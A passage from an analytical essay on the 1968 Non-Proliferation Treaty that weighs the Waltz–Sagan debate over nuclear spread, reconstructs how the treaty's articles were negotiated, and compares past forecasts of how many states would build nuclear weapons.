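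The Chinese government did not apply this argument to everyone. In the same statement, it complained that the Multilateral Force would put nuclear weapons into West German hands. It welcomed the bomb for those who opposed American power, and any government can make that kind of exception for itself and its friends. Abolition has also not come closer as the number of nuclear states has grown.

China was still outside the United Nations in 1968 and could not speak in the debate on the treaty, but Albania could. *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, a French Foreign Ministry note of 10 July 1968, described Albania as "entirely won over to the Chinese point of view" and said it condemned the very principle of the treaty. A footnote adds that Tanzania and Zambia, which also voted against the treaty, had just signed an economic agreement with China. China's complaint about the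 test ban applied even more to the new treaty, except that China was now one of the five states whose weapons the treaty accepted. China joined in March 1992.

### France outside the treaty

French diplomats objected in April 1968 that the treaty would "legalize discrimination between States", according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The question of the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968). On 12 June, Armand Bérard told the General Assembly that France would not sign because the real issue was effective nuclear disarmament, but that it neither condemned the treaty nor advised others to sign it. He said that France, like everyone else, did not want nuclear weapons to spread and would behave exactly as the states that joined.

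The promise committed France to little, since the treaty requires so little of a nuclear power. France would benefit if West Germany signed, whether or not France did too. An archive summary of a confidential message, *Pages 66-67 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), indicates that France would not object to others agreeing, or to inspection by the IAEA or by Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The French diplomats reported in July that the nuclear powers had noted the promise with satisfaction. They also thought that many non-nuclear delegations agreed with some of France's arguments but did not dare to say so.

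France's doubts were partly about the forecast. According to another archive summary, *Pages 111-112 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), the French thought that further spread was not very likely and that the great powers could control small states without nuclear weapons. They also expected the treaty to consolidate the five powers' monopoly and make them reluctant to disarm. But an apparently French document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive lists India, Israel, Japan, Sweden and even West Germany as countries that might seriously be expected to acquire weapons in the fairly near future.

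So the French government thought the spread of nuclear weapons was less dangerous than the Americans said, without claiming it was harmless, and it thought the treaty was unjust. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would sign after all. France did so in August 1992.

### Gallois and the deterrent of the weak

Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, went further than his government and argued in his 1960 book *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* that a small nuclear force could deter a great power. He reasoned that an aggressor compares what it would gain with what it might lose. An attack is not worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than *V*, where *V* is the value of the conquest, *D* is the damage the victim could do in return, and *p* is the chance that it would do it. The Soviet Union would gain far less by conquering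 France than by defeating the United States, so France needed a far smaller force than the Americans did.

Like many Europeans, Gallois also doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for an ally, and he concluded that a state needed its own bomb to be safe. Together, the two claims imply that many countries besides France should have nuclear weapons.

The difficulty is that *p*, the probability that France would retaliate, might be close to zero. If France destroyed several Soviet cities, the Soviet Union could destroy France, so a French president would be threatening national suicide. The French sociologist Raymond Aron pressed this objection in the early 1960s. Gallois could reply that the attacker would have to be nearly certain the threat was a bluff. When *D* is several cities, even a small *p* may be enough to deter an attack.

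### Waltz's argument

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz turned this reasoning into a general theory in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that because no authority above states protects them, each has to look after its own security, and the chances of peace depend on how easily it can do that without attacking anyone.

Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make deterrence easier because a country can punish an attacker without first defeating its army. In 1914 and 1941 governments went to war hoping to win, and knew that they would probably survive if they lost. Leaders often misjudge conventional wars because the outcome depends on allies, generals and luck. In a nuclear war, Waltz wrote, a country is uncertain whether it will survive. Its leaders need to predict only that a few warheads might get through.

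He set three requirements for a deterrent force:

- Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
- Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm.
- Nobody must be able to set the weapons off by accident or without authority.

Waltz thought small states could meet all three. Warheads are small and easy to hide, and a country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies guess that it had more. An attacker would have to know how many weapons the country had and where they were, and be sure that the country would not move or fire them first. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American air force promised that a strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest.

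Like Gallois, he believed that the weak could deter the strong. According to a 1979 estimate, China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and the Soviet Union had probably located almost all of them. He replied that "almost all" would not satisfy a Soviet leader who stood to lose Moscow. He answered Aron's objection by arguing that an attacked country cares more about its own territory than the attacker does, and that a weak country can lose a conventional war so quickly that its threat to use the bomb is easy to believe.

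Waltz's critics worried about who the new nuclear states would be. He called much of this worry ethnocentric, and pointed out that even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya had backed down when foreign action threatened their hold on power. More than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and he argued that no ruler would risk those cities to destroy Israel. He also argued that unstable governments rarely have the patience for a weapons programme, and that if one did get the bomb and then fell into civil war, the factions would have little use for it. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, notes that a later version of his argument used Iraq instead of Libya as an example of caution.

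He also cited China, whose bomb had frightened people more before China had it than afterward. Like the CIA's estimators, analysts at the State Department and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had expected a nuclear-armed China to be cautious, according to Burr (2014). China is an imperfect example, though, because it fought the Soviet Union on their common border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons.

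Waltz admitted that a small state might one day use its nuclear weapons, and that the survival of some countries could then be at stake. He thought the great powers would stay out and that a few explosions would sober everyone and end the fighting quickly. "If such states use nuclear weapons, the world will not end," he wrote. This is less reassuring for Pakistan or Israel than for the United States, because a conclusion about the world doesn't automatically apply to the countries most likely to be involved.

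He thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either a rapid one or none. Rapid changes in the balance of power are unsettling, he argued, and states need time to learn what the weapons prevent them from doing. He expected ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states "someday", with a new one joining occasionally. He thought the United States should press some countries not to build the bomb and quietly let others do so. In his view, a bomb made India safer because of the threat from China, and Pakistan safer because of the threat from India.

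On that view, the treaty is wrong for those two countries and unnecessary for most others. If the treaty kept the spread slow, Waltz had reason to welcome it, but he denied that it did. *Waltz Responds*, part of a later exchange, says the spread was slow because most countries feel secure enough without nuclear weapons.

### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, answered Waltz in a 1994 article. He revised it as "More Will Be Worse", his chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which he wrote with Waltz. Sagan argued that armed forces, which run nuclear weapons day to day, have their own habits and interests and may not do what is good for the state. He did not claim that the leaders of new nuclear states would be mad.

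He began with preventive war, in which a country attacks a rival before it can build a large arsenal. Officers tend to think war is inevitable in the long run, so they would rather fight now than later, and they leave the aftermath to politicians. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining of the US Air Force urged his colleagues to be ready for decisions that might mean general war before the Soviet Union could destroy the United States. President Eisenhower was not convinced. The next year he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" The Soviet armed forces prepared for a possible strike on China in 1969, but the Politburo did not approve it. Sagan feared that in a country like Pakistan, where the army had governed for more than half of the state's history, nobody would be able to overrule the officers.

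He also doubted that armed forces left to themselves would build weapons that could survive an attack. US Navy leaders did not want missile submarines, now the safest part of the American arsenal, and civilians had to push the programme through. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. A predictable routine can also make a large force vulnerable. In June 1967 the Egyptian air force had twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, but its dawn patrols landed every day at 7:30. The Israelis attacked at 7:45, when the planes were refuelling and the pilots were at breakfast.

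Sagan's evidence about accidents is the most alarming. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and somebody later altered the evidence to hide this from investigators. On 28 October 1962, American air defence headquarters heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because an operator had put a training tape into the radar system. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and which leave no time to correct a mistake. New nuclear states might also have fewer safety devices. UN inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design used so much uranium that the weapon would always have been close to going off.

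Waltz answered most of these objections. He denied that soldiers are keener on war than civilians, and thought generals particularly dislike the uncertainty of a nuclear battlefield. Sagan accepted that this might be true of military intervention in general, but not of preventive war. Waltz also thought a preventive attack would achieve little. In his view, Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in June 1981 only made Arab governments more determined and more secretive. Nobody attacked China in the years when Sagan thought its arsenal was vulnerable, which supports Waltz's view that a force only has to look as if it might survive an attack.

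Perrow's theory of accidents applies best to large arsenals on high alert, and new nuclear states have small arsenals. Sagan himself wanted the United States and Russia to become more like the newcomers, with few weapons, their parts stored separately, and civilians in charge of the warheads. But a bomb in pieces is easier to destroy in a surprise attack. A government that assembles it and moves it around in a crisis gives up some of the protection against accidents. Waltz's three requirements conflict in a crisis, when they matter most, and he gave no good reason to expect every new nuclear state to balance them well.

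The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This is true if the aim is to avoid any nuclear war, but it leaves out the conventional wars that Waltz thought the bomb would prevent. Whether preventing those wars makes up for the risk of a nuclear one depends on how large that risk is.

### The same ten states at different levels of risk

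Suppose the treaty stops ten countries from getting nuclear weapons for twenty-five years, its initial term, or 250 country-years in total. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill five million people, and that having the bomb would save an average of 2,000 lives per country each year by deterring conventional war, as Waltz hoped. These figures are illustrative, and only the yearly risk of nuclear war changes from row to row.

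| Yearly risk of nuclear war added by each new nuclear state | Chance of at least one such war in 25 years | Expected deaths in nuclear war that the treaty avoids | Net effect of the treaty, after 500,000 extra deaths in conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 125,000 | 375,000 lives lost |
| 0.1 per cent | 22 per cent | 1.25 million | 750,000 lives saved |
| 1 per cent | 92 per cent | 12.5 million | 12 million lives saved |

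The treaty stops the same ten countries in every row, but its effect ranges from doing harm to saving twelve million lives. It breaks even when the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.04 per cent, or one war for every 2,500 years of nuclear status. If the bomb prevented no conventional wars, the treaty would save lives in every row. Waltz's argument therefore requires both a low risk of nuclear war and deterrence that prevents a good deal of other fighting.

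Individual cases differ widely from the average. A Swedish bomb would probably have added little risk and prevented few wars, while bombs held by two hostile neighbours might add a lot of risk and prevent many wars.

### India and Pakistan since 1998

India tested five nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan claimed six tests by the end of the month. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan asked whether the result would be stability or nuclear war. Neither has quite happened. Near Kargil in 1999, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and the fighting killed hundreds of soldiers on each side. The two countries attacked each other from the air in 2019 and, on a larger scale, in May 2025, but neither has used nuclear weapons.

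Sagan's followers would point out that the Pakistani army planned the Kargil operation, and that nuclear weapons did not prevent it and may have encouraged it. Waltz's followers would reply that India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, and that every round of fighting stopped well short of the wars of 1965 and 1971. Waltz wrote in 1981 that deterrence does not cover disputed territory. That exception fits Kashmir well, but it also means his theory leaves out the places where new nuclear rivals are most likely to fight.

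The absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence than it looks. India and Pakistan have each had openly tested weapons for twenty-eight years, a combined fifty-six. If each country added a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war every year, the chance of getting this far without one would still be 57 per cent. If each added 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 95 per cent, so their record is consistent with either level of risk.

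Counting from the Soviet test of 1949, which ended the American monopoly, the nine nuclear states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 490 years. If the risk had been 1 per cent per country per year, the chance of no nuclear war in that time would be less than one in a hundred, so 1 per cent looks too high. But at 0.1 per cent the chance would be about 61 per cent, and in the example above the treaty is well worth having at that risk. Most of those 490 years also belong to the five older nuclear powers, and Sagan argues that new nuclear states will be more dangerous than those five were.

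## Whether a more equal treaty could have been had in 1968

Anyone who thinks Waltz was wrong about the danger has reason to prefer the treaty of 1968 to no treaty, but the non-aligned delegations in Geneva were comparing it with a fairer one. Whether they could have got one depends mostly on the bargaining between 24 August 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, and 12 June 1968, when the General Assembly approved the treaty.

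### What the other states got

The August draft banned the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons, included a right to peaceful nuclear energy and provided for a single review conference after five years. It left the article on inspection blank and set no end date for the treaty. Disarmament and the offer of peaceful nuclear explosions appeared only in the preamble, and an amendment could bind a state that had rejected it. The final treaty filled in the inspection article and added articles on peaceful explosions, disarmament and regional nuclear-free zones.

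The main demands, most of them recorded in the U.S. Department of State history, ended as follows:

| What other states asked for | Who asked | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| An article on disarmament | Mexico, then Sweden | Article VI, a duty to negotiate in good faith |
| A comprehensive test ban | Sweden, Mexico | A mention in the preamble |
| A cut-off | India | Nothing |
| A freeze on arsenals, or their destruction | Members of the non-aligned eight; Spain | Nothing |
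| A binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states | Romania, Yugoslavia | Nothing |
| Protection against nuclear attack | India, Romania | A Security Council resolution, outside the treaty |
| More access to civil nuclear technology | Mexico, Italy, Nigeria | A stronger Article IV, without guaranteed supplies of fuel |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Mexico wanted a service; Brazil and India wanted to make the devices | The service, in Article V |
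| Inspection of the nuclear powers too | India; Sweden, by stages and for civil plants | Voluntary American and British offers |
| Inspection arranged through Euratom | West Germany, Italy, the Benelux countries | Most of what they asked |
| A limited term | Italy, West Germany, Japan | Twenty-five years, then a conference on extension |
| Regular reviews | Sweden; West Germany, Romania and Spain wanted them automatic | Every five years if a majority asks |
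| Amendments that bind only the states that ratify them | Many non-nuclear states | Yes, but the nuclear powers kept their veto |
| A ban on nuclear help between non-nuclear states | Egypt | Nothing |

Nearly all the gains concern civil energy or the running of the treaty, and none limits an arsenal. The civil energy provisions did improve. The August text included a right to share in the exchange of information, and the final text, as Shaker sets out, also covers equipment and materials and obliges members to facilitate the exchange. Italy wanted more, and its foreign minister, Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissile material below the market price and that part of the payments go to a UN fund for developing countries. American officials thought this too much to pay for other countries' signatures.

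The limit on the treaty's term began as a much stronger demand. Italy and Japan first suggested that a member should be free to leave if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament within five years. Rusk and Foster told the Italian ambassador in February 1967 that Moscow would never accept this, and Rusk added that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of non-proliferation. The Americans later proposed holding a conference after twenty-five years and letting each state leave once the conference had met. The Soviet negotiators removed the right to leave, and Washington accepted this in return for Soviet agreement on inspection.

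Egypt proposed an amendment to close a gap in Article II, which does not stop a non-nuclear state from helping another one to build a bomb. The Soviet Union was willing to accept the change, but the United States was not, and after the long negotiations over the first two articles neither side wanted to reopen them.

### How Article VI got its wording

In the autumn of 1967, Burma, India and Romania asked for specific disarmament measures in the treaty, and the co-chairmen refused. Mexico proposed a milder version that mentioned the test ban, and the co-chairmen rejected that too. Their own article, in the draft of 18 January 1968, committed all parties to negotiate in good faith on effective measures "regarding cessation of the nuclear arms race and disarmament".

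Several governments tried to strengthen Article VI that winter. Brazil and Romania wanted it to impose a duty on the nuclear powers by name. West Germany wanted the preamble to list particular measures, and India again asked for the cut-off. The co-chairmen accepted only a Swedish amendment, which added an explicit reference to nuclear disarmament. The final text also has the words "at an early date", which the January draft lacked. IDSA objects that Article VI makes disarmament a duty shared by every member, with no special duty for the nuclear powers. That is a fair reading of the text, and the co-chairmen had rejected the Brazilian and Romanian wording that would have ruled it out.

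In May 1968, with the treaty already before the General Assembly, the two powers each proposed stronger terms to the other. The Soviet side wanted to adopt Romania's idea of a duty to negotiate for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons. The Americans would not accept such a ban even as part of general disarmament. They proposed that the treaty mention limiting and reducing strategic missiles, but the Soviet side refused, although it had spoken well of the idea in the Assembly's debate.

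It is hard to argue that the Soviet Union had to refuse a duty to negotiate about missiles. Less than six weeks later, on 1 July, President Johnson announced that the Soviet and American governments had agreed to hold talks on that subject. The duty would have required only the talks they were about to announce.

### Impossible, unwelcome or too slow

Washington had publicly favoured the test ban and the cut-off for years. But when Sweden asked for a mention of the test ban in the preamble, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, agreed only reluctantly and warned that he was not committing himself to the policy. In the summer of 1968, just after the treaty was signed, Foster's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the President to reaffirm both measures. Seaborg answered that the United States had to keep testing underground to develop warheads for two new missiles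 and for a missile defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the United States to stop working for a test ban in case the Soviet Union accepted it at a bad time.

ACDA argued that a cut-off would favour the United States, since the Soviet stockpile was only half as large, and that Moscow would probably refuse both measures anyway. ACDA lost the argument, and for the first time in years the American delegation in Geneva proposed neither.

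So the American part of the refusal was a choice. The Soviet part is harder to judge from American files, but the Soviet Union had the smaller stockpile and therefore an obvious reason to reject a cut-off. The two sides also still disagreed about inspection under a test ban. When Britain suggested a compromise in 1968, Washington privately called its inspection rules too weak, while the Soviet delegate publicly called them too strong. Even if ACDA had won in Washington, the Soviet Union would probably not have signed a treaty containing these measures. But nobody pressed the point very far. Burns (1969), in *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, notes that the Committee spent little time on other arms control measures between the end of July 1965 and April 1968.

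A freeze on missiles failed for different reasons. In March 1967 the Americans offered to open talks in Moscow on 12 April, but the Soviet government did not reply. It may have seen little to gain. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, had told his colleagues that a freeze then would leave the United States with a clear lead in intercontinental missiles, though the Soviet Union would be ahead in shorter-range missiles and defences. In September, less than four weeks after the August draft, McNamara announced that the United States would build a light missile defence against China.

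Johnson did not approve an American position on a freeze until 27 August 1968. Nobody could therefore have written the terms of a freeze into a treaty in June, though a promise to negotiate one would not have required them.

Equal inspection was the change closest to impossible, because the Soviet Union adamantly refused to let inspectors onto its territory. According to American records, it gave way on other points about inspection, but not on that one. In late 1967 Johnson tried to soften the complaint about unequal inspection by offering to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer, but the treaty required neither.

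Inspection could also have been made equal by requiring it of nobody. Two senior State Department officials suggested something like this late in 1967, to spare relations with West Germany and Italy. ACDA replied that non-nuclear states needed inspection to remove their suspicions of one another, and gave Egypt and Israel as its example. I find that hard to dispute. Dropping inspection would have treated nuclear and non-nuclear states more equally, but it could have made the treaty less useful to the non-nuclear states.

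### Promises not to use the bomb, and to help its victims

The American and Soviet governments had each prepared a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, but they disagreed about which states it should cover. Kosygin's 1966 version protected states with no nuclear weapons on their territory, which left out West Germany. American officials drafted theirs the same year but kept it private until autumn 1967. It protected any state that had given up nuclear weapons, unless that state was taking part in an attack assisted by a nuclear power. Foster told Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman, that any attack by a NATO or Warsaw Pact country would count as assisted. Moscow still refused, because the American version treated countries with nuclear weapons on their soil like countries without them.

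India, Sweden and Egypt had no nuclear weapons on their soil and no nuclear ally, so either version of the promise would have covered them. In the spring of 1968 Soviet diplomats suggested limiting it to members of the treaty outside the nuclear alliances. Washington reacted coolly. West Germany, which had asked for a clause against nuclear blackmail, would certainly have resented being left out. But the United States could make such promises when it wanted to. On 1 April 1968 Vice President Hubert Humphrey signed a protocol to the Latin American nuclear-free zone treaty, under which the United States would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. A similar promise to the non-aligned states looks the most obtainable of all the failed demands.

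The non-nuclear states got a different kind of assurance, about what would happen after a nuclear attack. In February 1967 the Soviet Union gave India a draft declaration that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state would create a "qualitatively new situation" requiring the Security Council to act. L. K. Jha, the Indian prime minister's secretary, took the draft to Washington in April. Rusk disliked it. He told Gromyko in June that the promise could bring the United States into conflict with the Soviet Union if Moscow took China's side in a war between China and India, and he did not want to risk a nuclear war to get India's signature.

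Only Resolution 255 survived. The American, British and Soviet delegates read out matching declarations on 17 June 1968, according to Burns, and the Security Council adopted the resolution two days later by ten votes to none. Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. American diplomats had instructions to say that their government was taking on no "new legal obligations", and ACDA's historians concede that the text added nothing to the UN Charter. Since each permanent member has a veto, the resolution was also no use against an attack by one of its sponsors.

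### Whose signature mattered

American analysts had considered this question before there was a joint draft. In *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement*, a State Department intelligence memorandum, Hughes (1965) expected Sweden, like West Germany, to resist at first and then probably sign once many others had. Hughes also thought Sweden might reserve the right to leave if the nuclear powers made no lasting progress on disarmament. If Hughes was right, a reluctant state lost most of its bargaining power once the text was complete.

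West Germany won concessions during that period. It and the other Euratom countries feared that IAEA inspectors would duplicate or replace their own. An American draft of March 1967 would have brought in the IAEA automatically if the two agencies had not reached an agreement within three years, but the Euratom countries got that clause removed. The final treaty let them negotiate with the IAEA as a group. West Germany also obtained an American statement that East Germany's signature would not amount to recognition. Roshchin told Foster privately that the Soviet Union would not complete its ratification until West Germany joined. The Soviet government agreed to ratify on 24 November 1969, four days before West Germany signed.

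India mattered at least as much to the treaty's purpose but got much less. In February 1968 the American ambassador, Chester Bowles, tried what the U.S. Department of State history calls a "hard-sell" approach. When the Indians did not respond, he suggested talks among India, the United States and the Soviet Union. Washington turned the idea down on ACDA's advice, expecting India to sign once it saw it was isolated. An Indian cabinet committee decided on 18 April not to sign the treaty as it stood.

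Other governments used their bargaining power to get assurances for themselves. Australia wanted to know how close a member could legally come to building a bomb, in case India or Japan suddenly left the treaty. American officials answered that a member could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material under inspection, but could not build a prototype of an explosive device. Japan got an official definition of "nuclear explosive devices". Italy got a promise that the treaty would not prevent the United States from supplying fuel for an Italian nuclear-powered warship.

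Several of these countries also wanted progress on disarmament, and West Germany, Italy and Japan had said they disliked an unlimited commitment without it. They and the non-aligned eight might have been formidable together, but they never bargained as a group. Sweden told the Americans in private that the test ban and cut-off it wanted did not have to be adopted with the treaty. After that, Washington had little reason to concede either measure.

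### The Assembly's debate and vote

The General Assembly resumed its session on 24 April 1968, and a week later the two powers presented a resolution endorsing the treaty. They found 27 co-sponsors within days, but none in Latin America and only two among the black African states. Ghana and Kenya were dissatisfied with the security assurances. They were also angry that the United States was pressing them to endorse a treaty that South Africa, which was close to being able to build a bomb, was not prepared to sign. Mexico circulated amendments on peaceful uses, peaceful explosions and disarmament. The Americans feared that considering any of them would lead to many more, and when Fisher made this argument the Chilean delegate accused him of using "arguments of authority".

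On 13 May the American and Soviet delegations counted only 60 to 80 votes in their favor in an Assembly of 124. Two days later they decided to look for "cosmetic changes". By 23 May they had agreed to strengthen Article IV, revise the article on peaceful explosions largely as Mexico wished, and add to the preamble a paragraph on the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The resolution now merely commended the treaty and asked the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament talks. The new version attracted twenty more co-sponsors, thirteen of them Latin American.

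The United States and the Soviet Union had said for weeks that amendments were dangerous, then accepted several in ten days because they were short of votes. The non-nuclear states clearly had some power in the Assembly. They used it mostly for civil technology, where the two powers could give way without losing much.

In the debate on the revised text, Egypt spoke for the treaty as a co-sponsor. Israel supported the resolution but asked for changes. India and France said they would not sign. Nigeria was still critical of some provisions but had concluded that the treaty was the best obtainable and that African states should sign it to keep their continent free of nuclear weapons.

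The resolution passed by 95 votes to 4. IDSA states that all eight non-aligned members of the Geneva Committee abstained, but the roll-call shows that only Brazil, Burma and India did. The mistake makes a divided group look united. All eight governments had demanded a balance of obligations, but Ethiopia, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and Egypt voted for a treaty without a cut-off, a test ban or a freeze.

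William Epstein, who followed the negotiations closely and whom IDSA cites, wrote that most of the 95 states that voted in favour thought the treaty unbalanced but better than none. He also quoted an American official who called it the "biggest con game of modern times".

### What the hurry was for

In the spring of 1968, the usual argument against holding out for a more equal treaty was weak. The argument was that new nuclear states would appear in the meantime, but a few more months spent negotiating Article VI would probably not have produced one. American estimators expected a new programme only in India, which was not going to sign, and Israel may already have had a weapon.

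Political deadlines drove the two delegations. The Johnson administration wanted the Senate to approve the treaty before the election campaign. Both powers also wanted to finish before a conference of non-nuclear states, which Pakistan had first proposed in 1966. Late in 1967, a group of 21 countries called for it to meet from 11 March to 10 April 1968, just before the Assembly took up the treaty. The two powers could not stop the conference, so they agreed to vote for it if its sponsors would wait until August. The delay meant that non-nuclear states lost the chance to meet on their own while the text could still be changed.

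Hurrying turned out to have one large advantage, since a treaty still under negotiation in the autumn of 1968 might have stalled. On 1 July, 62 countries signed. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, and Italy, which had decided to sign, changed its mind. The American historians believed that West Germany would probably have signed if not for the invasion. The missile talks, which the Soviet government had proposed to open in Geneva on 30 September, did not begin before Johnson left office.

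Nobody in Washington had planned for the invasion, but officials had seen how easily events could delay an agreement with Moscow. After the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, they waited nearly two months for a Soviet answer on a draft that was almost ready.

### The conference of September 1968

The Conference of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States opened in Geneva on 29 August. The United States and the Soviet Union attended but said nothing in the public sessions and worked through sympathetic allies. A two-thirds majority rule helped them.

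Latin American delegations proposed a further conference to draw up an agreement on the security of non-nuclear states. Pakistan added the phrase from Resolution 2028 about an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities. The proposal passed in committee but failed in the full conference by one vote. The delegate of Dahomey (now Benin), who had supported it in committee, did not arrive in time.

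The delegates agreed easily on disarmament. They voted 76 to none to call for a test ban, a cut-off and other measures, and 79 to none to call for early American–Soviet talks on strategic weapons. These were requests, made after the treaty had opened for signature, and they set no consequences if the nuclear powers ignored them. Brazil won a resolution asking the nuclear powers to take the main responsibility for financing nuclear programmes in developing countries. The United States opposed it, saying it would not accept such a burden simply because it had nuclear weapons.

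The Americans had gone to Geneva with instructions to treat the conference as a "one-shot affair". They could not stop the delegates from asking the Assembly to consider another conference, but the final resolution no longer included a plan for a permanent committee of non-nuclear states.

### How much more was within reach

Negotiators could have had a somewhat more equal treaty in 1968, but not a fully equal one. The disagreement is over how much the improvements would have been worth.

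Critics can point to three clauses that the United States and the Soviet Union could have accepted. Article VI could have named the limitation of strategic missiles, because the Americans had proposed it and the Soviet Union was about to agree to talks on it. The two powers could have promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-aligned members, since both of their own formulas already covered these states. Automatic reviews would have meant only some uncomfortable meetings for them. None of these clauses would have required new inspections or taken any warheads out of service, so the usual excuses about verification do not apply. In May 1968 the two powers showed that they would amend the text when they needed votes. If the non-nuclear states had held their conference in March and agreed on a minimum they would all insist on, they could have asked for these clauses while the two powers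 still needed their votes.

The treaty's defenders can reply that these clauses would have left the five arsenals unchanged. The cut-off, the test ban and the freeze would have limited them, but the American records show no sign that Washington and Moscow would both have accepted any of the three by June 1968. Threatening not to sign would have worked only if the states making the threat were prepared to go without a treaty. Sweden was not, and India had decided against this treaty for reasons that better wording would not have removed. Even at the September conference, where the nuclear powers had no vote, a meeting about security guarantees could not win a two-thirds majority. On this view, the non-nuclear states took what they could get, and if they had held out, the invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later might have left them with nothing.

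## How many states would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty

Most of the states that voted for the treaty in June 1968 thought it was unbalanced but accepted it because they expected it to keep down the number of nuclear states. How good a bargain they made depends on how many states would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty. Joseph Nye, the American political scientist who ran President Carter's non-proliferation policy, gave a common answer in a March 2024 column for Project Syndicate. He wrote that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the two dozen Kennedy had predicted for the 1970s, and concluded that non-proliferation works when governments make it a priority.

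Subtracting the nine countries that have nuclear weapons from Kennedy's twenty-five leaves sixteen that policy is supposed to have kept from building them. Nye credits non-proliferation policy in general, but the treaty's supporters often credit the treaty itself. That conclusion holds only if Kennedy's figure was a sound forecast of a world without the treaty, and if the treaty alone kept it from coming true.

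### Scoring the forecasts

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed six decades of predictions by American intelligence agencies and outside experts. Both groups usually expected more nuclear states than appeared, and the outside experts expected more than the agencies did. In 1962 Leonard Beaton, a British writer on strategy, argued with John Maddox that the right incentives could keep capable states from building weapons. But by 1966, after China's test, Beaton thought there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

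The table below counts Israel from 1967 and India from 1974.

| Forecast | Nuclear states expected | Nuclear states at that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, for 1970 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| McNamara, for 1973 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| CIA estimators of June 1963, for 1973 | 6 to 8 | 6 | 0 to 2 |
| Kennedy, for 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 | 8 or 13 |
| Kennedy's highest figure, for the 1970s | 25 | 7 or 8 in 1979, depending on when one counts South Africa | 17 or 18 |
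| Beaton, for 1995 | 32 | 8, leaving out former Soviet republics that were returning weapons to Russia | 24 |
| Kennedy's highest figure, against today | 25 | 9 | 16 |

A writer can credit the treaty with keeping anywhere from zero to twenty-four states from building nuclear weapons and still be correct about which states have them. Yusuf adds to the confusion by writing that Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, which would credit the treaty with four more.

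McNamara's forecast is more useful than Kennedy's because it named specific countries. Of the eight he thought might have weapons by 1973, only China and Israel did. India exploded a device in 1974, and South Africa built bombs later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any.

So six of the eight had no nuclear weapons in 1973, but the treaty can explain at most four of those cases, because India and South Africa had not joined. Of the other four, Sweden and Australia had ratified by the end of that year, while West Germany and Japan had signed but did not ratify until 1975 and 1976. Signing may well have influenced West Germany and Japan, since a government that means to ratify has little reason to start a bomb programme. But the treaty explains these four cases only if the countries would otherwise have built weapons within a decade, which the CIA's estimators did not expect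 any of them to do.

McNamara's longer table gives a similar result. Fifteen of its nineteen countries never built a bomb. He judged that Moscow would not have let three of them build one, and he rated the motive of nine others as low or very low. That leaves West Germany, Sweden and Egypt. He could have been wrong about the nine, but anyone who credits the treaty with preventing sixteen arsenals has to assume that most of them would have been built by countries that McNamara thought had little desire for a bomb.

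McNamara also missed Pakistan and North Korea, which appear neither among his eight countries nor in the longer table. He expected too many nuclear states in Europe and too few in Asia. Yusuf writes that every country that eventually built weapons had been on a list of suspects. That may be true of all the lists from six decades taken together, but it isn't true of McNamara's list, the one behind the most famous forecast.

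### Who built, who stopped and who never started

The countries that forecasters worried about ended up in very different positions:

| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Built weapons and still have them | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Built weapons and dismantled them | South Africa |
| Inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
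| Worked towards a weapon, or towards the option of one, and stopped or were stopped | Among others Sweden, Switzerland, Egypt, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Libya |
| Appeared on forecasters' lists but had no weapons programme | Among others Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Austria, Finland, Mexico |

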